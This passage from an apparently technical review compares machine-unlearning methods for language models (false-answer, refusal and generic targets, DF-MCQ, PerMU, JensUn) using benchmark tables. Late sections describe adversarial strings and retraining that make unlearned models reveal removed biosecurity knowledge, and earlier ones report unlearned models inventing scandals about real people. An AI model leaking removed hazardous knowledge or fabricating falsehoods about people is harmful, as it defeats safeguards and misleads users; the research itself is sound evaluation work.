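Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, which applies even when a model trained on false answers passes every open-ended question. They argue that training on false information adds knowledge without removing any. They picture a model's knowledge as a network in which, for example, a person is linked to a birthplace. False training adds links to other cities but leaves the original link in place, and a well-chosen question can still bring it out.

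For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that training on five false birthplaces leaves the true one with a probability of 1%, gives each false one 19%, and spreads the remaining 4% over 200 other cities. The model will almost never name the true city when asked an open question. But if a multiple-choice question lists the true city beside three of the 200 others, it is 50 times as likely as each of them, and the model will pick it about 94% of the time.

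Sun and colleagues define a fact as unlearned when the model is as uncertain about the answer as a model trained without that fact. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and highest when it is spread evenly. A few false alternatives raise the entropy, but not to the level of a model trained without the fact.

The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ten little-known people from the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built for their revision of the Harry Potter method. The false-information method was Liu and colleagues' name swap, which trains on passages about other people with the name changed. AltPO wasn't tested, which matters because the name swap, unlike AltPO, has no term that lowers the probability of the true answer.

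Each yes-no question tests one candidate answer. For example, the correct answer to "Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Rantzau?" is yes, but it becomes no if Geneva replaces Rantzau. Each multiple-choice question has five options, including the true answer and one of the false answers from the name-swap training.

| Test | Original model | Name swap | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses open questions | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
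| Says yes to the true answer | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Says yes to a false answer absent from training | 47.7% | 100% | 65.5% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, forget set | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, related facts to keep | 76.7% | 73.1% | 63.2% |

The multiple-choice row is the best evidence for the objection. The name-swap model's replies to open questions were mostly wrong, but it still chose the true answer from a list of options 37% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing. For one pair of people, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

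The yes-no result is weaker evidence against the name swap than Sun and colleagues take it to be. The model still confirms every true answer, which they count against the method, but it also confirms every false one. A user who asks about ten possible birthplaces gets ten yeses and can't tell which is right, so the behavior is bad but doesn't leak the answer. The more strongly they trained the method, the more often the model said yes to everything.

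DF-MCQ, the last column, is their own method. Its name stands for distribution flattening over multiple-choice questions. The model first writes 20 passages about the person, and a language model turns these into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Training then pushes the model's probabilities over the option letters toward an even spread:

$$\mathcal{L}_{flat} = \sum_{i} D_{KL}\big[P_\theta(c \mid x_i)\,\|\,U(c)\big] = \sum_i \big(\ln C - H_i\big)$$

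$C$ is the number of options, $U$ gives each of them probability $1/C$, and $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's choice on question $x_i$. Minimizing the loss is therefore the same as maximizing the entropy. This doesn't require the correct option, since the aim is to make the model's choice uniform whatever it believes. A second term keeps the model's choices on questions about 100 other people close to the original model's.

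This training contains no refusals, yet the model declined 92.7% of open questions about the person. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 88.2%, though it needed more trainable weights to do so. Sun and colleagues attribute the refusals to the small number of options in multiple-choice questions. An open question has too many possible answers for a method to make them all equally likely, but in a multiple-choice question the option letters hold nearly all of the probability. The easiest way for the model to give the options equal probability across hundreds of these questions is to lose the knowledge, and a chat model that lacks knowledge usually says it doesn't know.

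The setup still steered the model toward refusing, even though it did not train on refusals. After each epoch, Sun and colleagues asked the model for a passage about the person and adjusted the learning rate so that it would reply that it had no information. Even so, it is notable that forgetting spread from one question form to a very different one. The reverse failed in the refusal experiments, where training on open questions barely changed multiple-choice answers.

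DF-MCQ's chance-level score on multiple choice is less impressive because it was trained on multiple-choice questions. Training also lowered its accuracy on related facts by 13.5 points, compared with under 4 for the name swap. The model still answered yes more often to true answers than to unfamiliar false ones (77.6% against 65.5%), but the test had only 23 true statements, so that gap could be noise or some surviving knowledge.

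### Whether more alternatives remove the knowledge

Sun and colleagues concede that they see no clear boundary between hiding a fact and removing it. They write that with enough different false answers, dropping the original link would be easier for the model than memorizing every alternative. In effect, this argument supports AltPO's use of several answers per question. Mekala and colleagues varied the number of answers on TOFU's 10% forget set. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own replies, and the model that never saw the forget set scored 0.89.

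| False answers per question | Forget quality | Confidence in its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The unlearned model's confidence falls steadily as the number of answers increases, but forget quality peaks at five answers and then drops. This could be partly because forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles one that never learned the facts, and at ten answers the unlearned model is much less confident than that one.

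None of this directly answers the multiple-choice objection, because a model can be unsure which of ten invented professions to name and still recognize the true one in a list of options. Settling the point would require testing AltPO models trained with one, five and ten alternatives on yes-no and multiple-choice questions.

There is also evidence that contradictory answers do harm. Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, from pairs of passages about the same person. The gradients opposed each other in fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages, but in nearly half of pairs of invented passages written independently of one another. The researchers suspect that these conflicting updates disturb the weights and damage unrelated knowledge.

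To test the idea, they built a consistent false life for each person. They extracted the person's real attributes, had a language model change them together so that a new birthplace came with the matching country, and generated 500 passages from the result. A pattern-matching script threw out any passage that strayed from the profile. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mixtures of consistent and inconsistent passages:

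| Share of consistent passages | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 |

Forgetting improved only when every passage was consistent. Retain accuracy was nearly the same in the first and last rows, and in both it was far below the original model's 0.921.

The two findings seem to conflict. AltPO does best with five answers that contradict each other, while passage training does best with no contradictions among its examples. The most likely explanation is that AltPO's rejected term already makes the true answer less probable, so the false answers only have to replace it, and contradictions among them do little harm. Passage training has no such term, so it needs its examples to agree. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in benchmark, retain loss and measure of forgetting.

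### False facts about real people

The writers in TOFU are fictional, so inventing a profession for one of their fathers harms nobody. When the subject is a real person, the plausible answers used for training are false statements about them, and the unlearned model will repeat these or make up others. Someone who asks a company to remove their details from a model could end up with a false biography in it.

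Gu and colleagues count this as a failure of unlearning even when the original fact is gone. Under their definition of honest unlearning, a model should acknowledge that it doesn't know, and they argue that a fabricated answer misleads users more than an admission of uncertainty. Users can't tell from the reply alone that it is false. The problem also extends beyond privacy. In one of their examples, a model unlearned with RMU gave a fabricated description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks.

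However, a model that never saw the data would also invent answers, and a model that declines every question about a person reveals that something was removed. Mekala and colleagues leave open which behavior is right and suggest that developers adjust it after unlearning. They also propose filtering out low-confidence replies, which gives them another reason to want several alternative answers.

Models can produce falsehoods after unlearning even when they weren't trained on false answers. Peleg and colleagues made a Llama model forget the legal guardianship of the singer Britney Spears, then asked which widely publicized 2007 incident came to define her crisis. The correct answer is that she shaved her head. Models trained with NPO and with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, neither of which has a replacement target, invented sexual scandals about her. Peleg and colleagues call this unacceptable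 on ethical and legal grounds, and their own method trains the model to refuse. Developers who choose false answers as targets can at least read them before training, whereas with untargeted methods they don't know what the model will say.

Training on false answers can also make a model invent answers on other topics, a problem that reading the training data won't reveal. Ye and colleagues tested unlearned models on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark covering topics unrelated to the forgotten people. Scores are the share of cases without hallucination, so higher is better.

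| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusals, cross-entropy | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| Refusals, DPO | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| Invented content, DPO | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Invented passages, cross-entropy | 0.382 | 0.706 |

AltPO lost about 25 points on both Llama and Mistral. The refusal methods lost between 5 and 10 points on Mistral and gained points on Llama, though the gains are probably an artifact, since a model that refuses too much can score well on a hallucination test. Still, the gap between these methods and AltPO is large on both models. RWKU found a similar pattern on Llama. Training on invented biographies cut the model's F1 score on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, from 53.5 to 25.8, while refusal training raised it to 59.3.

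These losses are harder to reconcile with AltPO's results on TOFU, where utility on real authors and world facts stayed at 0.62. The retain set may explain the difference, since TOFU supplies thousands of true question-answer pairs in the same style as the forget set and RWKU supplies none. If so, a developer with a good retain set could limit how far the forgetting spreads, much as Yuan and colleagues limited over-refusal by changing the retain loss. Ye and colleagues are less hopeful because they think targeted fine-tuning can partly repair over-refusal, while truthfulness takes a great deal of training to improve even slightly.

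False answers are a greater risk in reasoning models. *CiPO* trains these models on false answers together with reasoning that leads to them. Its prompt for the reasoning specifies short, confident steps that lead logically to the answer, and its prompt for the false answer rules out any mention that the answer is counterfactual. A user who opens the reasoning to check a doubtful claim would find an argument for it.

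The remedies for weak forgetting can make the misinformation worse. The consistent false biographies that improved forgetting for Ye and colleagues teach the model a single believable life story about a real person, repeated in 500 passages. AltPO's contradictory answers at least leave the model uncertain. ReLearn's vague replies avoid the problem almost entirely, because nearly anyone can be reached through "conventional electronic channels". But some questions have no useful vague answer. A model asked for Stephen King's first published novel can either name a book or, in effect, decline.

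## How do the targets compare when whole methods face the same unseen questions?

Most of the experiments so far compare one new method with a few older ones. Two larger studies test refusal, generic-label and untargeted methods on the same questions. No kind of target clearly wins in either study, and in both, choices such as the retain loss and the tuning affect the scores about as much as the target does.

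Wang and colleagues built UGBench to test forgotten facts with questions in rephrased, alias, reversed and one-hop form. The first version, from 2025, compared 13 methods. The July 2026 version, which supplies the scores below, compares 15. These include three variants each of GA, NPO and the "I don't know" baseline, one with no retain loss, one with the ordinary prediction loss and one with the divergence penalty.

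Wang and colleagues ran the methods on Phi-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, two small models from 2023. The trained and rephrased questions come from TOFU and from a set of questions about the Harry Potter books. The alias, reversed and one-hop questions come from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset that researchers also use to test edits to a model's facts. A model fine-tuned only on the retain set provides the score to expect from one that never saw the forget set. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to bring the methods to similar utility, so differences in the scores roughly reflect how much each method forgets.

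Two of the methods differ from the originals they are named after. For the Harry Potter method, Wang and colleagues subtract probabilities with a strength of 1, whereas Eldan and Russinovich lowered only the logits that had risen in the reinforced model, with a strength of 5. The "DPO" baseline, according to the formula Wang and colleagues give, is ordinary fine-tuning toward "I don't know", with no rejected answer.

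They cite the original DPO paper for this baseline, so their code could differ from the formula. The scores suggest that it follows the formula. On rephrased questions about 1% of the TOFU authors, the baseline left the true answer with an average probability of about 60%, compared with 31% after NPO and 29% after GA. A loss with a term against the true answer would usually have lowered that probability further. This isn't proof, because the original DPO can also reduce its loss by making the refusal more likely.

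### Five question forms on the smaller model

The table gives results for Phi-1.3B, with no retain loss added to GA, NPO or the "I don't know" baseline. Each cell lists ROUGE recall, then the probability of the true answer, both in percent. Lower scores mean more forgetting, and the first row shows how low a score can reasonably go.

| Method | Trained wording | Rephrased | Alias | Reversed | One-hop |
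|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forget set | 44.6 / 14.3 | 43.6 / 14.1 | 50.4 / 17.0 | 50.4 / 17.0 | 49.1 / 19.1 |
| Harry Potter method | 71.7 / 40.9 | 62.3 / 31.4 | 91.4 / 83.6 | 96.8 / 86.3 | 99.4 / 94.8 |
| "I don't know" | 75.9 / 48.7 | 68.8 / 38.7 | 96.5 / 84.9 | 82.5 / 63.8 | 98.6 / 92.5 |
| GA | 77.1 / 49.9 | 66.9 / 40.4 | 92.4 / 83.3 | 84.5 / 69.9 | 98.8 / 91.1 |
| NPO | 68.7 / 38.4 | 59.9 / 32.4 | 92.1 / 82.7 | 85.3 / 68.9 | 99.3 / 92.9 |

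The first two columns are questions about Harry Potter and the other three are from ZsRE, so a jump from the second column to the third reflects a change in dataset as well as question form. The comparison model's scores on alias and reversed questions are identical to two decimal places, which suggests that one is a copy.

On the Harry Potter questions, all four methods score lower on the rephrasings than on the trained wording. A model that learned the facts from one wording probably answered the rephrasings less well even before unlearning. Without its scores from before unlearning, we can't tell how far each score fell or whether the forgetting carried over fully to the rephrasings.

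Wang and colleagues take high scores on rephrased Harry Potter questions on Llama-2-7B as evidence that existing methods generalize badly, but the scores were just as high on the trained wording. GA had ROUGE scores of 93.5 on the trained wording and 93.1 on the rephrasings, and the "I don't know" baseline had 92.2 and 89.8. These runs had hardly removed anything, so they provide little evidence about how far forgetting spreads once it happens. The methods may have had so little effect because they were tuned to preserve utility.

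The ZsRE results are better evidence that the methods share a weakness. After every method, the true answer kept a probability of 83% to 85% on alias questions and 91% to 95% on one-hop questions, compared with 17% and 19% for the model that never saw the facts. The scores were almost the same whether training supplied a refusal, a generic continuation or no replacement. However, the table with these scores omits ZsRE's trained questions, so part of the weakness could again be weak forgetting overall.

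The very high one-hop scores also raise doubts about the test, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters is unlikely to reason its way to nearly every answer. It may have learned the one-hop answers as separate facts during the fine-tuning before unlearning. If so, a model that can still answer when Prince Charles's son was born has not necessarily kept the link from Charles to William.

The four methods clearly separate only on reversed questions. The "I don't know" baseline forgot the most, with an answer probability of 63.8%, and the Harry Potter method forgot the least, with 86.3%. This may not mean that a refusal target reaches further than a generic one, because the methods that forgot more reversed facts also lost more utility, which Wang and colleagues measure with questions about real authors and world facts. The utility score was 62.1 for the "I don't know" baseline, 64.1 for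 NPO, 64.4 for GA and 68.6 for the Harry Potter method, compared with 70.0 for the model that never saw the facts.

### Refusals and the words of the true answer

The TOFU results distinguish the text a model generates from the text to which it still assigns high probability. The table gives the same two scores for Llama-2-7B on rephrased questions, at three forget-set sizes.

| Method | 1% of authors | 5% of authors | 10% of authors |
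|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forget set | 37.2 / 15.5 | 35.8 / 12.3 | 34.5 / 12.1 |
| Harry Potter method | 50.0 / 53.6 | 50.6 / 53.4 | 48.2 / 57.2 |
| "I don't know" | 27.5 / 60.5 | 41.6 / 69.3 | 30.5 / 68.5 |
| GA | 43.4 / 29.1 | 46.0 / 60.2 | 44.3 / 59.3 |
| NPO | 44.1 / 30.9 | 47.3 / 61.5 | 44.3 / 60.7 |

Refusal training has the lowest ROUGE score at every size and also the highest answer probability. The refusals therefore carried over to the new wording to some extent, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that they work best close to the form used in training. At 1% and 10%, the ROUGE score is below that of the model never trained on the authors. That model's invented answers share several words with the true ones by chance, while a refusal shares almost none, so ROUGE makes refusal training look like more thorough forgetting than never having trained on the authors at all.

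Wang and colleagues also measured how likely the models were to give the true answer in different words. At the 1% size, this probability was 17.5% after refusal training, 11.5% after the Harry Potter method, 10.7% after NPO and 9.5% after GA. Rewording the question as well raised each figure slightly, for example to 12.6% for the Harry Potter method. The researchers attribute weak generalization partly to these paraphrased answers surviving unlearning and partly to traces of the answer in the models' middle layers.

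A refusal loss does not include the true answer, so it cannot directly suppress paraphrases of that answer. GA and NPO penalize one wording of the answer and affect others only indirectly. Collecting every paraphrase of every answer would be slow, so Wang and colleagues looked for a target that suppresses all of them at once.

### PerMU: the model's own prediction without the fact

Their method, PerMU, belongs with the generic-label targets, but instead of swapping names it damages the question until the model fails to recognize it.

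It first finds the tokens in a forget-set question that the model depends on most. For each token, it takes the gradient of a loss with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Wang and colleagues build a matrix from this gradient,

$$H = g^\top g$$

and use its largest eigenvalue as the token's sensitivity. Because $H$ is a single gradient multiplied by itself, that eigenvalue is just the gradient's squared length. A token scores high if a small change to its embedding would change the loss a lot. PerMU then adds random noise to the embeddings of the top 40%.

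The model being unlearned processes both the clean question $x$ and the noisy version $x'$. The target for the next token $v$ is the difference between the two predictions:

$$p_{target}(v) = p(v \mid x') - C\,p(v \mid x)$$

In the paper's example, the question is which sport Lionel Messi plays, and the reply so far is "He plays". With the clean question, the model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.83 and "football" 0.12. Noise on the name obscures who the question is about, and "the" becomes the most likely word at 0.57, with "soccer" below 0.01. With $C$ at 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues use, the target for "the" stays near 0.57, while the targets for "soccer" and "football" are about −0.08 and −0.01.

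Training minimizes the cross-entropy between this target and the model's prediction, plus an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Some of the target's entries are negative, so it isn't strictly a probability distribution. A negative entry reverses the usual effect of the loss, so unless the code clips these values, PerMU performs weak gradient ascent on "soccer", with a weight of 0.08 instead of 1, while it trains the model toward "the". The subtraction covers every token the clean question makes likely, which should help with the problem of "Ron" and "Hermione" each rising when the other is pushed down.

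The table below shows the probability of the true answer, in percent. The third column gives the best result among the four methods above for each test, which is a stricter comparison than using any one of them throughout. The TOFU results are for Llama-2-7B, and the others are for Phi-1.3B.

| Test | Never saw the forget set | Best of the four | PerMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, rephrased, 1% | 15.5 | 29.1 (GA) | 17.9 |
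| TOFU, rephrased, 5% | 12.3 | 53.4 (Harry Potter method) | 31.6 |
| TOFU, rephrased, 10% | 12.1 | 57.2 (Harry Potter method) | 40.9 |
| Harry Potter, trained wording | 14.3 | 38.4 (NPO) | 31.4 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased | 14.1 | 31.4 (Harry Potter method) | 29.2 |
| ZsRE, alias | 17.0 | 82.7 (NPO) | 75.3 |
| ZsRE, reversed | 17.0 | 63.8 ("I don't know") | 55.3 |
| ZsRE, one-hop | 19.1 | 91.1 (GA) | 68.1 |

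PerMU has the best score in every row, and on rephrased questions about 1% of the TOFU authors it comes close to a model that was never trained on them. Its lead is smallest on the Harry Potter rephrasings and largest where GA and NPO become less effective as the TOFU forget set grows. On one-hop questions it does better than the other four methods, but the true answer is still more than three times as likely as it should be.

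The paper's headline gain on rephrased questions is 40.73%. It comes from the 5% row, where PerMU scored 31.6% and the Harry Potter method scored 53.4% (lower is better). This comparison leaves out ECO, which corrupts a prompt's embeddings when a classifier decides that the prompt concerns the forget set. ECO scored 36.9% on the same test, so PerMU's score was only 14% lower. ECO changes no weights, so it wouldn't help someone releasing a model's weights, which is a fair reason to prefer PerMU.

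Another method, ULD, trains a small assistant model to memorize the forget set and then subtracts its logits from the original model's. It reached 41.2% on the 10% row with a lower ROUGE score than PerMU, and on ZsRE it matched PerMU's answer probability on reversed and one-hop questions (54.8% and 67.7%). The two methods performed similarly even though ULD subtracts a prediction built with an assistant model and PerMU subtracts one built with noise. Among these results, this similarity is the best hint that the kind of target matters.

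On TOFU, PerMU's utility was slightly higher than that of the model that never saw the authors, but on reversed questions it was only 62.5, about as low as the "I don't know" baseline. Its gains also shrink on long documents. When Wang and colleagues unlearned WMDP material from Vicuna-13B, an older chat model, PerMU scored 80.2 on ROUGE and the other methods scored between 81.0 and 83.2.

### Written answers on biosecurity

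Fan and colleagues object that teaching a model about TOFU's fictional authors harms it before unlearning begins. They found that models followed instructions much less well after learning the TOFU and MUSE data, so any study of side effects would start from a damaged model. They therefore used WMDP, which covers knowledge that a model picked up in ordinary training.

They applied 12 methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The forget set was plain text on biosecurity and the retain set was general text from Wikipedia. For the refusal methods, they had GPT-4o rewrite the forget text as question-answer pairs. They tuned each method's learning rate and retention weight and trained for 125 steps.

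WMDP studies usually count how often the model gives the correct option letter the highest score. Fan and colleagues also had the model write out its answer and scored it by entailment. The question still lists its four options, and two worked examples in the prompt show the expected format, such as "C. tiger", so the test is less open than its name, "Open-QA", suggests.

| Method | What replaces the answer | Entailment score |
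|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.70 |
| ELM | What a novice would write, token by token | 0.38 |
| DPO | A refusal | 0.24 |
| RMU | Nothing (random activations) | 0.16 |
| IDK+AP | A refusal | 0.07 |
| NPO | Nothing | 0.02 |

ELM is the novice-and-expert method of Gandikota and colleagues. Fan and colleagues group it with the refusal methods because its novice prompt steers the model toward refusal-like replies. IDK+AP combines refusal fine-tuning with the answer-preservation loss of Yuan and colleagues.

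A model that had completely lost the knowledge but still followed the format would score about 0.25 by guessing. A score far below that means the model has stopped choosing among the options, so leaving out the target may not work as well as it first appears. DPO's 0.24 may come from guessing or from a mixture of refusals and correct answers, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

NPO's 0.02 comes partly from broken text. On one biosecurity question, the original model gave the right option, the NPO model repeated "@nate", and the RMU model produced an English phrase that didn't answer the question. The entailment model scores both the NPO and RMU replies as containing no true answer, as it does a refusal.

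This difference does not show up in multiple-choice accuracy, which was close to chance after both NPO (0.28) and RMU (0.27). Fan and colleagues looked at the logits of the four option letters and found that RMU kept them in roughly their original range but reordered them. NPO pushed all four to almost the same value near zero and gave much higher logits to meaningless tokens, so the model was no longer likely to write any of the letters and had no real preference among them.

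NPO also damaged other knowledge more. Accuracy on MMLU was 0.46 after NPO and 0.60 after RMU, and the gap was much wider on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. DPO scored about as well as the original model on IFEval and GSM8K. But the refusal methods did clearly worse than the others on multiple-choice tests of the biosecurity knowledge, which Fan and colleagues see as a main reason these methods are unpopular. Averaged over the two kinds of test, RMU and its relatives offered the best balance, followed by the refusal methods and then the methods that work like NPO.

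### The best refusal method

Fan and colleagues write that DPO did best among the refusal methods on written answers, but in their table IDK+AP did better on forgetting, scoring 0.07 against DPO's 0.24 (lower is better). DPO has the better claim if general ability also counts, because IDK+AP damaged it markedly more.

The damage is surprising, since the AP loss kept refusals from spreading on TOFU. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the refusal half of the method. Ordinary prediction loss keeps raising the probability of the refusal until the model is almost certain to write it. DPO only raises that probability relative to the original answer's, and its effect weakens once the gap is wide.

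They tested this explanation by training with DPO for a few epochs before switching to IDK+AP. With this warm start, the model kept more utility and still unlearned effectively. They suggest that a refusal is a sudden change from the model's usual reply, and that DPO helps by introducing it gradually. Developers normally train chat models in the opposite order, with plain fine-tuning first and DPO afterward.

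The retain set may be another cause. On TOFU it contained questions in the same style as the forget set, but here it was Wikipedia prose, which gives the model no example of a question it should still answer. If this matters, adding ordinary question-answer pairs might have helped as much as the warm start, but the study didn't test this.

The refusal methods also differed in how well they resisted attack. Fan and colleagues used an automated search for strings of text that, when added to a prompt, make a model reveal what it should have forgotten. ELM had almost no resistance to these strings, while IDK+AP was barely affected. NPO and similar methods generally resisted better than RMU, though Fan and colleagues suspect this is because the resulting models can no longer write well enough to leak anything.

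They then retrained the models for 100 steps on the forget text. Models unlearned with ELM, DPO and RMU recovered more of the lost knowledge than those unlearned with NPO and its relatives. Among the refusal methods, DPO best preserved the forgetting after further training on unrelated tasks, such as math problems and judging the sentiment of film reviews, but it had no consistent advantage after training on the forget text. A developer who expects users to fine-tune a released model for their own purposes might reasonably care more about the results for unrelated tasks.

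### What changes along with the target

These studies compare whole methods, which differ in much more than their targets. DPO and IDK+AP both train on refusals to GPT-4o's questions, yet their entailment scores differ by 0.17, a larger gap than the 0.08 between DPO and RMU, which share neither a target nor a training format. The refusal methods were also trained on questions and NPO on running text, so Fan and colleagues' ranking can't separate the effect of the refusal target from the effect of the training format.

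UGBench controls for this better by giving GA, NPO and the "I don't know" baseline the same choice of retain losses, but the scores still vary widely. On rephrased questions about 5% of the TOFU authors, the "I don't know" baseline had a ROUGE score of 41.6 with no retain loss, 27.8 with the ordinary prediction loss and 45.6 with the divergence penalty. The retain loss alone accounts for that 18-point spread, whereas the Harry Potter method, GA and NPO are less than five points apart on the same test. The probability of the true answer varied much less, from 65% to 71%, so the retain loss mostly affected how often the model refused.

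Results also depend on who does the tuning. Gandikota and colleagues found ELM far more effective than RMU on WMDP's biosecurity questions, but Fan and colleagues, starting from the same Llama model, found that RMU produced better forgetting on those questions than the refusal group that includes ELM. Each team had more reason to tune some methods well than others, and 125 steps with one batch size may suit RMU better than ELM.

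Whole-method comparisons still help a developer choose a method, and they can rule out strong claims for any one target. Every basic method failed alike on ZsRE's alias questions, so a refusal or a generic label does not seem to be enough to make forgetting broad. Measuring the target's own contribution would require an experiment that changes only the replacement text and keeps the loss, training questions and tuning fixed. Mekala and colleagues' comparison of IdkPO with AltPO came closest, but it used only the trained questions.

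## Is narrow forgetting caused by the target or by the questions used in training?

The evidence suggests that narrow forgetting depends more on the training material and the loss than on the target, although most of the relevant experiments vary only one of these. Several comparisons in which refusal training appears to cause narrow forgetting change two at once. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues, the refusal methods trained on question-answer pairs, while NPO trained on running text. If refusal training then suppresses answers to plain questions but not multiple-choice answers, either the refusal or the question-answer format could be the cause.

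Ye and colleagues attribute their result largely to format, and two other results fit this. Jin and colleagues trained DPO and NPO on biographies, using an invented biography as DPO's target, and both methods produced roughly even forgetting across question forms. Wang and colleagues trained GA, NPO and an "I don't know" baseline on the same facts, and all three failed similarly on alias questions. When trained on the same material, methods with and without a target showed much the same pattern of forgetting across question forms.

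### Five targets under one loss

*Unlearning That Lasts* introduces a method, JensUn, that trains the model to answer every forget-set question with the same short string, by default "No idea". It measures how far the model's prediction is from the wanted token with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

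The forget loss adds this up over the tokens of the target string $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \sum_{i=1}^{|t|} \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, t_{<i}) \,\|\, \delta_{t_i}\big)$$

Here $\delta_{t_i}$ puts all the probability on the target's $i$-th token. The retain loss uses the same divergence to compare the model's predictions on retain answers with the original model's.

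Because $\delta_{t_i}$ has only one possible token, the divergence depends only on the probability $p$ that the model gives that token:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p \log p - (1+p)\log(1+p)\big]$$

The Jensen-Shannon loss falls from about 0.69 to zero as $p$, the probability of the target token, rises from 0 to 1. Cross-entropy, the loss in ordinary refusal training, is $-\log p$ and has no upper limit. The difference matters most at the start of training, when the model gives the true answer a high probability and "No" a very low one as the first word. At $p = 0.01$, cross-entropy pushes the target token's logit up about 43 times as hard as the Jensen-Shannon loss does. Neither loss has a term for the original answer.

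The JensUn team tested the method on 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, with 400 retain questions on related topics such as Pompeii. Three small language models wrote 15 paraphrases of each forget question. The unlearned model received each paraphrase alone and again after three random items from the retain set, and a fact counted as remembered if Gemini 2.5 Flash judged any one of the replies correct. Retain accuracy is the average over six paraphrases. The win rate compares replies to general instructions with the original model's, so 0.5 means equal quality. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with accuracy in percent:

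| Method | Forget accuracy, worst case | Retain accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 52.6 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 2.0 | 63.8 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 16.0 | 0.27 |
| RMU | 19.0 | 51.9 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 32.0 | 71.3 | 0.42 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 52.3 | 0.47 |

JensUn's refusals therefore carried over to every test paraphrase. But the model had also trained on varied wordings, with five paraphrases of each question in addition to the original. The test wordings were still new to it, because a fourth language model wrote the training paraphrases.

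Training on paraphrases turned out not to matter for JensUn. When it was trained on the original wording alone for 60 epochs, its worst-case forget accuracy was 1%, or one question in 100. That run used the same number of training examples as training on six wordings for 10 epochs. Paraphrases also made little difference to the other methods. RMU scored 19% with or without them, while NPO scored 6% with them and 3% without.

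The team also tested models trained without paraphrases on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions and on questions with hints. JensUn scored 0% on both. Refusal training on one question form therefore carried over to another, whereas rejection tuning carried over poorly in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The team didn't test the forgotten facts with multiple-choice or reversed questions, where refusals had their worst results.

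The JensUn paper tested whether the target's content matters by trying four replacements for "No idea": a hash sign, a comma, a blank space, and "No idea" followed by a marker that ends the reply. All five versions balanced forgetting and general ability better than any competing method, so a target doesn't have to express ignorance, or mean anything, to work across paraphrases. The model trained on hash signs answers a question about the Battle of Talas with a row of hash signs, and the one trained on blank space leaves the answer blank.

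This is the cleanest comparison of targets so far, because the questions, the loss and the model stay the same. However, each of the five targets is a single string used for every question. The team did not try a different false answer for each question.

Changing the loss had a far larger effect than changing the string. With "No idea" as the target and Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of Jensen-Shannon divergence, the two lowest learning rates left forget accuracy at 74% and 72%, almost where it started. The highest rate cut it to 1%, but retain accuracy fell to 2.6% and the win rate to zero. The team tried only three learning rates, and a value between the two highest might have worked better. The same refusal on the same questions produced almost no forgetting, a ruined model or an apparently excellent result, depending on the loss and the learning rate.

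The 0% score does not show that the knowledge is gone, because the judge grades only the replies, and a model that still stores the answer passes if it replies "No idea". When the team fine-tuned the unlearned model for 600 steps on 200 unrelated questions, on subjects such as geography and sports, worst-case forget accuracy rose from 0% to 27%. None of those questions contained the forgotten facts, so about a quarter of the answers must have survived in the weights. When the model had been unlearned for 2,000 steps instead of 200, accuracy rose to only 8%, which suggests that longer unlearning removed more of the knowledge.

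The retain score is also generous, because the model trained on the same 400 retain questions, though the test used new paraphrases of them. Retain accuracy fell during the first 50 steps and returned to its original level only around step 175, although forget accuracy had reached zero by step 100. The model seems to have first learned to refuse too widely, then learned from the retain set which questions it should still answer. Accuracy on a related historical topic outside the retain set might not have recovered in the same way.

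The team also ran JensUn on RWKU, where the forget set consists of passages about ten famous people. This run nearly separates the effect of the refusal from that of the question-answer format, because it trains the model toward "No idea" without using questions. On Phi-3 Mini, worst-case accuracy fell from 91.0% to 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and from 78.6% to 6.1% on plain questions, drops of about 75 and 73 points. Jin and colleagues trained on refusals to questions, which lowered recall far more on plain questions than on fill-in-the-blank sentences. JensUn's similar drops on both forms seem to come from training on passages, although the loss and the model differ too. Accuracy on neighboring knowledge also dropped by about 18 points on both forms.

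The same RWKU table includes rejection tuning on questions, but that result can't show whether the target or the questions cause narrow forgetting. The method left accuracy at 89.1% and 74.8%, so it removed too little knowledge to measure the breadth of forgetting. The JensUn paper used the benchmark's default settings for this method but searched for the best learning rate for most of the others.

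### Redirecting the person instead of the answer

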